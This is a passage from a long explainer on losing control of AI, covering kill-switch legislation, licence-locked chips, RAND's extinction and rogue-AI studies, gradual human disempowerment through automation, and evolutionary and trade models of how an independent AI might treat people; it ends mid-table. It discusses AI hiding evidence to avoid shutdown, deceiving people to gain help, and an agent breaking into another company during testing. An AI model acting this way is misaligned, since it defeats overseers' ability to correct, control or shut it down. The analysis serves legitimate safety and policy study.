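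One reader drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the board had plenty of support at first and lost it only when it became clear that there was no good reason for the dismissal. He thought switching off an AI would work too, as long as there was a real reason. He is probably right about an AI that people catch mid-attack, but early evidence is rarely so clear. Experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's agent had gone rogue even after it broke into another company. An AI trying to keep running would also have reason to keep the evidence unclear.

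The blog recommends giving the decision to an independent body with clear criteria, like the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that has gone off course, and rehearsing the shutdown. In July 2026 Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed part of this in the US Congress with the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee.

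The bill has large gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it seems to leave out new models in their first months on sale. It also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies do not offer to others, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-seeking companies.

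Another proposal would build the switch into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid licence. An AI now keeps running if people hesitate to shut it down, but on these chips it would stop unless somebody renewed the licence. Versions of the technology exist, though the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. Every country with access to advanced chips would also have to take part, and chips sold before the scheme began would keep working.

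If all of this failed, governments would have few good options left. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND considered three measures the United States might take alone against an AI that had spread around the world: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, or releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He found none of them reliable, and the first two would do enormous harm to people. But he was considering an AI that might already be able to run without human maintainers, and he left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. If the AI still needed people for repairs and new chips, they would have slower and less destructive options.

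The slower options require governments to agree on what they are facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible. A government that wrongly blamed a rival might retaliate against a country whose help it needed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments have no common framework for responding to such incidents and no consensus on which warning signs matter most.

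### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people can avoid this contest by never giving AI the means to start it. In Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone*, they define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability is a property of the AI system, while power depends on the surroundings people place it in, which they can design.

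Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the difference between what an AI is able to do and what people let it do with Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI". The description begins with abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, then moves on to things an AI can do only if somebody lets it, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials and giving directions to people. Similarly, however clever an AI was, it could not replace a medical researcher if society did not allow AI systems to run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea that beyond some level of capability people could no longer stay in control. They expect companies to have strong business reasons to supervise their AI, as with self-driving cars, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

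The Substack writer dkalish argues in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the main disagreement is over whether more capable models will inevitably be more powerful. People who fear superintelligence assume they will, so they concentrate on making loss of control less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that assumption, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

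Capability and power are different things, but capability can help an AI get power that nobody meant to give it, as it helped the agent that broke into Hugging Face. More often, people will hand over the power because an agent that cannot act is less useful to them. Andon Labs, for example, had to give Luna a budget and let it recruit staff to find out whether it could run a shop.

Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure to use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first. But it argues that the West must keep control over the technology's direction and must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. A government that believes this will find it hard to keep AI out of its armed forces.

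Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any country to keep a lasting lead, because hundreds of thousands of specialists share the knowledge needed to build AI. If they are right, no single AI is likely to be far more capable than the rest, and people could use some systems to help them resist another. But many companies and governments would then have comparable systems, and all of them would have to withhold power from those systems. Humanity could choose to do this collectively, but no single company or government could decide it for the others.

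Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that letting AI make important decisions does not in itself disempower people, who may still have the right to overrule it, something to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. By this standard, a hospital that uses AI for every diagnosis has kept its power if it could return to human doctors next week, but has lost most of it if it has dismissed those doctors, whatever its contract with the AI company allows.

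### What dependence protects against

In 2025 RAND published a study that treats an AI's need for people as one of the main obstacles to AI causing human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human as extinction.

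The team examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war and could not rule out a pandemic. Extreme heating was a true extinction threat, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's admission that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. In every case, the AI would need four things:

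- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI that didn't meet all four conditions would fail. Vermeer calls extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible, and thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

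The condition about maintainers makes dependence a stronger protection than AI Impacts' self-destruction argument does, since that argument works only if the AI cares about its own survival. RAND's reason applies even if it doesn't. People are so numerous and scattered that some would survive the initial catastrophe, and an AI that had stopped running could not go after them. But to meet this condition, the AI would only have to outlast the survivors, which doesn't require self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. A remnant of the AI with solar panels and a stock of spare parts might run for years.

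Critics objected that the team had considered only three threats, and that an AI much more intelligent than the researchers might think of others. Nobody can test or dismiss this objection. They also argued that the study should not have required a threat to kill everyone, because conquerors seldom do. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch commander surrendered within a day. An AI that had gained control of humanity could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with people. One defender of the study replied that RAND had deliberately limited it to extinction. That is a fair defence, but it means the study offers no reassurance about takeover.

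### Rulers who need their subjects

Germany went on to rule the Netherlands for five years while Dutch officials, police and railway workers did much of the work. In September 1944 about 30,000 railway workers went on strike at the request of the Dutch government in exile. The Germans brought in their own crews to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. Around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. The occupiers had depended on Dutch labour, but they could replace enough of it, and they made sure that most of the harm from the strike fell on the Dutch.

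A ruler who is weaker than all his subjects together can still make them obey, even if nearly all of them want him gone, by making sure that anyone who disobeys alone will suffer for it. An AI that still needed people for physical work, like the one Cotra imagines, might rule in the same way. If it ran the telephone and computer networks, it would be well placed to notice people organising a strike.

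But an AI would have to find human followers, whereas a human ruler starts with some. Until robots could punish people, the AI would need humans to do it, and those humans could change their minds. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in December 1989 on the day his army changed sides. Depending on police and soldiers might therefore be more dangerous to an AI ruler than depending on miners.

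The number of people the AI needed would also matter a great deal. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra said that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Lee didn't think people would put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece, or at least hoped they wouldn't.

If 999 in every 1,000 people refused to work for the AI, about 8 million would still be willing. That would be 8,000 candidates for each place if the AI needed a thousand workers, but too few if it needed tens of millions. Lee's doubt therefore matters a great deal if his own estimate of the number of workers needed is right, and very little if Cotra's is. Recruitment would be harder in either case because some willing people would live too far from the work or lack the skills for it.

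Lee also seems to imagine workers who know that an AI is in charge and resent it. Many might not know, because a miner who sells copper to a company that sells cable to a data centre has no reason to ask who controls the data centre. Others might know and not mind if the pay was good. People can refuse to serve an AI only if they can tell that they are serving one and somebody else can pay them.

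### Whether people would get warning

To stop depending on human workers, an AI would first have to practise their jobs. People would probably notice, because running mines and chip factories takes a lot of land, machinery and time. People might themselves ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild its whole supply chain, though AI Impacts considers this request obviously dangerous. Cotra suggests that a near-term model attempting a takeover would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this.

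These signs would warn of an AI acting on its own, but companies may openly give AI the same practice because it is profitable. A chip factory that let AI run one production line, then ten, then the whole plant would announce each step to its shareholders. Cotra notes that the AI industry is not a heavily regulated consumer industry, and that if a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the business. People would see AI learning to operate without them, but few would consider it a warning. Regulators might want to intervene at some point, but RAND researchers found no straightforward rule that would limit risky combinations of AI and robotics without also hindering innovation.

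It might not be obvious when that point had come. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones in the automation of an industry. At "adequacy", machines can keep producing something without people, however badly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output because they get in the way, as they now do when they help computers play chess. As far as anyone knows, no major industry has reached even adequacy. Modern farms, for example, would lose their entire harvest without people, even though they depend on machines for well over 90 per cent of it.

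The effect of a strike by human workers would depend on which of these milestones AI had reached. At adequacy, a strike would still be catastrophic for the industry. At parity, the AI could do more damage by stopping work than the people could. At supremacy, a strike by people would help the industry. People would therefore have the best chance of setting terms around the time of adequacy, but Cotra thinks they won't easily be able to tell when it arrives, because nobody would hand an industry over to AI that could barely run it. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it had got there. An AI also can't know that it could run the mines and factories without people if nobody has tried, so acting early would be a gamble.

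Cotra expects that by the time AI reaches supremacy in producing AI, every country will rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried. Whether militaries become fully automated depends on what governments choose to deploy as well as on what AI can do. A government could keep people in its armed forces, but it would then be weaker than a neighbour that automated fully. An army without people would also have no soldiers who could change sides, as Ceaușescu's did.

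## Losing control without a takeover

A soldier can refuse an order, a worker can strike and a taxpayer can protest. If governments and companies automate these people's work because machines do it more cheaply, people lose much of this influence, even if no AI seeks power and every AI does what its owner asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss could happen step by step, as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people, and be as permanent as a takeover.

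### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people something close to what they want. People achieve this partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible cause matters more: these systems cannot run without people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and you have money to spend because somebody needs your work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers.

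States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even dictators a reason to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues think this education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later. Cultures need people too, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. This limit on harmful ideologies would weaken if AI could spread ideas by itself. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and people found they could easily get other companies' models to behave like Sydney. This did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

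Competition pushes institutions to replace people with machines. A firm that has humans check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals for the same reason. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect machines to take, so human skills may decline before machines can do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces or the government does. In the second, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities. Absolute disempowerment requires much more to go wrong, since a rich society would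 have to fail to share even a little of its wealth.

### From lost wages to lost influence

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. Its companies then automate most jobs, and total income doubles.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 36 |
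| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government has more money than before, but much less of it comes from workers. A general strike, which would once have stopped most production and tax revenue, would now stop little of either. A technical college used to pay for itself through its graduates' taxes, but now it is mainly a cost. The companies can put most of the government's income at risk by threatening to move their data centres abroad, so ministers have a strong reason to listen to them before they listen to workers.

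The unemployed might ask for a basic income, which the government could easily afford. They would then depend on a government that no longer needed them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would protect themselves from the economy by relying on a state with less reason to serve them. Meanwhile the companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades, to win rules that favoured further automation.

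The weakest step in the argument is from revenue to influence, because the unemployed would have as many votes as before. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, yet politicians work hard to please them. But pensioners have working children, and workers expect to grow old, so a government that mistreated pensioners would anger people whose work and taxes it needs. No democracy has yet had an electorate whose work and taxes were almost unnecessary, and the nearest examples are countries whose governments rely on oil revenue.

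### The oil-state comparison

Binder, whose growth estimates assume full automation, writes that it "could make every state a petrostate." He argues that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people.

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free health care and schooling but have little say in how they are governed. These two countries illustrate relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

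Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil causes dictatorship. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for other differences. He suggested that oil money let their rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that many of these countries might have been dictatorships even without oil. They followed individual countries over time, some of them since the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic.

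Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil and began to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. A state that collected most of the profits from AI would resemble a modern oil state. One that taxed those profits lightly would depend more on its citizens, but the AI companies would be more powerful.

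A 2014 study by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark is the most useful for testing Binder's claim. It covered 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Dictatorships that came to depend more on natural resources were less likely to become democratic, but greater dependence had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So the evidence gives some support to the view that automation would help dictators stay in power, but much less to the claim that it would turn every state into a petrostate.

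But Norway still needs its people to staff its army and hospitals, and they pay a lot of income tax. Even a dictator with plenty of oil needs human police. Full automation could remove all these needs at once, which oil has never done, so the record of oil-rich democracies is only limited reassurance.

### What people can no longer do

Loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Things that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, don't count as goals.

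Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to choose and change their goals. They must be able to find out what is happening, decide what to do and act. They must have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of their organisation must also work towards compatible goals.

Under this definition, people can lose control that they would still have under the usual one. A hospital that has dismissed its doctors can still switch off its AI, but the hospital has lost control of the care it exists to provide. People can also lose control without AI gaining it. If people flooded the courts with AI-generated evidence, judges might no longer be able to establish the truth, even though no AI would be running the courts.

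People can also keep a formal power without really using it. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea launched a promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. The company's investigation reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some had signed off without opening the attachments. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports a similar fear on a much larger scale from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who worries that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

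People can lose a skill without losing control. Most people can't light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they are better at lighting fires because they can buy matches. Control depends on how much people can do overall with the tools they can count on having. Chin and colleagues cite research on management consultants who used AI. Those who worked closely with it throughout gained skills in using AI, and those who gave it selected tasks improved at their own work. Those who handed over both the analysis and the judgement gained neither kind of skill.

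The definition is so broad that it covers many failures that have little to do with the future of humanity, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that people have long been losing control in this sense. But unlike the usual definition, it also counts the loss of skills.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the machine is safer. Mills cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical,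 safety-critical cases" over to AI. Mills noted that Amodei had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought society might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to job losses. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's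 AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

The rivals' stated positions are close to his. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a terrible idea. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on these limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability.

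Not everyone believes these statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his public record, but thinks no AI company has a workable alternative to letting AI take charge, other than not building superintelligence. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects more fundamentally to the optimistic version of a handover, in which a benevolent AI runs the world. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

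In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose influence mainly through the tasks AI completes, so Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks doesn't answer them. Ministers could ask AI to advise on a law, draft it and explain what existing law means. Even if they still made every final decision and nobody handed over the government, they might become unable to govern without AI. A promise to keep people in charge doesn't prevent this, but slower deployment or a limit on AI's capabilities might, if companies adopted one.

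### Votes, shares and advisers

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds the process up but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements, strikes and changes in public opinion. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. He also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause social conflict before the AI arrives. There are already signs of resistance. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

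Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that each country and company has a reason to carry on while the others do, and that those gaining from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture. These are reasons resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would. Resistance is also more likely to succeed early, while governments still need workers and soldiers.

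The law also gives people control. Voters can change it, and owners decide what their machines do. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies that AI would run and people would own, notes that the owners would not naturally let the AI spend company assets on its own goals. But it adds that an owner might rationally pay a successful AI a salary by letting it use some of those assets. Because the company is making money, shareholders may also approve decisions they can't follow, and a shareholder who insisted on understanding everything would earn less.

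People could also make up for lost wages by owning the machines. If everyone in the imaginary country held an equal share of its companies, the 180 of profits would go to the people who used to earn the wages. In the United States, though, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Spreading ownership more widely would take political power, so it would be easier before people lost their bargaining position. *Position* argues for taxing AI early for the same reason.

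Even broad ownership might not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A government can also reduce payments from a shared fund. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. Two years later, voters elected a governor who had promised to restore it in full, but residents again received only about half in his first year.

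AI itself might help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent each person faithfully and keep up with fast negotiations. An honest delegate could warn its user that a new law would weaken voters, and millions of delegates could help people organise against it. This is a good answer to the worry that people won't notice what is happening or won't be able to coordinate. But even a delegate that presents its user's case perfectly may have nothing to offer in return, because it doesn't restore the bargaining power people had when others needed their work.

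Delegates might not preserve people's own judgement either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people's first competitors will be teams of humans and AI, rather than AI alone. If these teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well than work done by people alone, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it.

Companies can reverse a decision to rely on AI, and some have done so. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant typically resolved problems in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Service later got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Chin and colleagues recommend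 introducing AI slowly, reducing its responsibilities when it does worse than what it replaced, and always keeping a fallback.

But Klarna could hire people because many still knew how to do the job. A hospital system that had stopped training surgeons twenty years earlier would need more than a decade to produce new ones, and might have nobody to teach them. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence.

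### Signs that it is happening

Figures on wages, taxes and skills would help to show whether the process had begun.

| What to measure | What would be a warning | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | A fast, lasting fall as AI spreads | About 54% in American businesses outside farming in late 2025, down from about 63% around 2000 |
| Taxes on work | Governments living mainly on profits from AI | Payroll taxes were over a third of US federal revenue in 2024; individual income taxes, which also cover investments, were about half |
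| Retained skills | People doing worse without AI than before they had it | One study of doctors found a decline |

The fall in workers' share of income began long before modern AI, so most of it must have other causes. The fall still casts doubt on the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that this share has been remarkably stable for over a century, although they used a broader measure that has changed less. US tax figures show that the federal government still depends heavily on taxing people's earnings.

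Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, sees current employment as evidence against the argument. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people who expect AI to sideline humans would have predicted far more joblessness by now, given what AI can do. He is right that capability alone has been a poor guide to job losses. But wages may give little warning if, as Growiec argues, demand for human work keeps rising until machines take over the last step of a task. National accounts also divide income between labour and capital without showing how much comes from AI, so Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of GDP separately, along with its share of major corporate decisions.

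A decline in people's skills may be an earlier warning sign. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

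Software companies may face a similar problem. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September. This shows how much work the company has delegated, but not whether its engineers could still do it themselves. Anthropic could find out by having some of them work without AI for a few weeks, much as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

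## What an independent AI would do with humans

People could not protect themselves from a self-sufficient AI by going on strike or cutting off its supplies. Their safety would depend on whether it had some other reason to leave them alone. Butler hoped that machines would treat us kindly because they needed us. In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, that reason can disappear well before AI becomes fully independent.

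### When helping people pays

In the model, when a shared fault affects a family of AI systems, people tend to restore the ones that have helped them. Each family, or lineage, consists of copies that share software, infrastructure and a way of behaving. In each generation (one cycle of training and release), a copy either uses some of its resources to serve people or uses all of them to make more copies.

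If people offer no other reward, natural selection favours lineages in which this share of the copies helps:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

The symbols mean:

- p: the chance of a shared failure in any generation
- c: the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping
- s: the probability that people restore a copy that helped (they restore a selfish one by mistake with probability 1 − s)
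- r: 2s − 1, which is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake
- hA: the lineage's own capacity to restore its copies after a failure
- hH: people's capacity to restore the copies they choose

The formula applies when s is above one half. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance against a failure. The second term accounts for the selfish copies that people restore by mistake, and the third accounts for the repairs that AI can do itself.

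Suppose that a failure occurs in one generation out of ten (p = 0.1), helping uses a fifth of a copy's resources (c = 0.2), people judge correctly nine times in ten (s = 0.9), and r = 0.8. If the AI can't restore itself, f* is 0.5 − 0.1125, or about 0.39. If it can, f* falls from 0.39 by 1.125 times the ratio hA/hH and reaches zero when that ratio is about 0.34.

Selection favours a mixture of copies that help and copies that don't. Suppose that there is one failure in ten generations and that restored copies multiply as usual. People restore only a tenth of a lineage that never helps, so it ends up with 10 per cent as many copies as it would have had without the failure. A lineage that always helps comes through the failure much better, but it makes a fifth fewer copies in each of the nine normal generations. It ends up with 12 per cent of what the lineage that never helps would have had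 without the failure. A lineage in which 39 per cent of the copies help ends up with about 20 per cent of that number.

The table gives f* for other values, with the same p and c.

| AI's repair capacity relative to people's | People right 80% of the time | 90% | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
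| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In these examples, AI stops helping while people are still much better than it is at repairs. It might stop abruptly. Lo and Zhao show that if a lineage can spend resources on its own repair capacity, selection favours whichever use of those resources protects it more, helping people or self-repair, so helping stops altogether once self-repair protects it more. Helping could also stop without any improvement in technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, a growing AI population has to share it. A lineage that started with a tenth of people's capacity per copy would lose its reason to help by the time AI numbers had grown about three and a half times. This limit would not apply to a fault that one software patch could fix in every copy.

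Help from only some of the copies may also not be enough. In the model, helpful copies make the human population grow and selfish ones make it shrink. Leaving aside the growth people would manage on their own, if one selfish copy does as much harm as one helpful copy does good, at least half of the copies must be helpful for people to survive alongside a very large AI population. A share of 0.39 would be too low. If a helpful copy does twice as much good as a selfish one does harm, a third is enough. Chance differences in the number and timing of failures decided the outcome of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them.

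Lo and Zhao warn against treating their thresholds as forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the inputs. They also assume that the copies in a lineage choose independently, which seems especially doubtful. A mixture offers insurance only because of that independence. If all the copies acted alike, as copies of one program well might, a lineage would gain nothing by mixing, and selection would favour always helping or never helping. The AIs in the model also don't plan, whereas a real AI might help until it no longer needed repairs and then stop.

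Rewarding help in normal times would change the result. In the worked example, selection would favour copies that always helped if people gave the copies they judged helpful extra resources equal to a quarter of what a copy normally produces. This would hold however good the AI was at repairing itself. Such a reward could work even on an AI that needed nobody, as long as people still had something it wanted.

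### Trade with a better worker

Comparative advantage is a well-known economic reason to think that people would still have something to offer an independent AI. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less than others do to complete it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so both gain if she hires Betty.

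An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to find prime numbers and is better than people at everything. While its chips are controlling a repair robot, they can't look for primes. So it might hire a person to look after its servers in exchange for, say, the formula for a vaccine.

This shows that there could be work for people, but not that they could live on the pay. Suppose a robot can look after the servers for $5 a day, including the value of everything else the AI could have done with the robot and the chips. The AI will then pay a person at most $5 a day for the same work. Suppose also that the land needed to feed that person would earn $20 a day if it were covered with solar panels. The person's food will cost at least $20 a day, because otherwise the landowner would switch to solar panels. The AI and the worker would both gain from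 a job at $4 a day, but the worker would still starve because the wage wouldn't buy enough food.

The competition for land could be very unequal. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land might supply an average of 10 kilowatts over day and night, enough to run one server of the kind that Binder expects to replace more than a hundred people.

Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They write that an AI short of energy will have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They think trade could last if the AI is short of chips instead, because people don't need chips to live and the AI could pay them generously in energy. But an AI short of chips would build more chip factories. In a fully automated economy, the shortage might last only until those factories were running, after which energy or materials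 would limit growth.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, is more hopeful. It argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, and that the people who own AI will spend their gains on things other people can make. When a reader objected that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not enough pay to eat, the author agreed. An AI outside human control would keep its own gains, so the jobs that depend on its owners' spending would disappear. Another post, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted them. People who own land or power stations could live on the rent, but only while the AI respected their ownership.

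Comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, but leaves out the option of taking what the other side has. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that when Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' work was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. His other example is horses, which are also the subject of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

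Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI would not leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Such an AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Someone could sell him a biscuit for $77 only if he wanted it that much and had no cheaper way to get one. Similarly, people could trade for the sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce itself.

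Trade also takes effort. Somebody has to explain the job, check the work and settle disputes, which is why a restaurant may turn down an untrained volunteer on a busy night. Both sides have to understand the deal too. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked how anyone could give dogs property rights without other people soon cheating them out of everything. People trading with a far more intelligent AI might need the same protection from being cheated, and only the AI could provide it.

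### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make trade more attractive than war, at least for a time. Because an AI is legally property, its owner may erase or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to strike first, and so do people who expect it to. Salib and Goldstein model the choice as a game with illustrative payoffs, in which an attack by people includes shutting the AI down.

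| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
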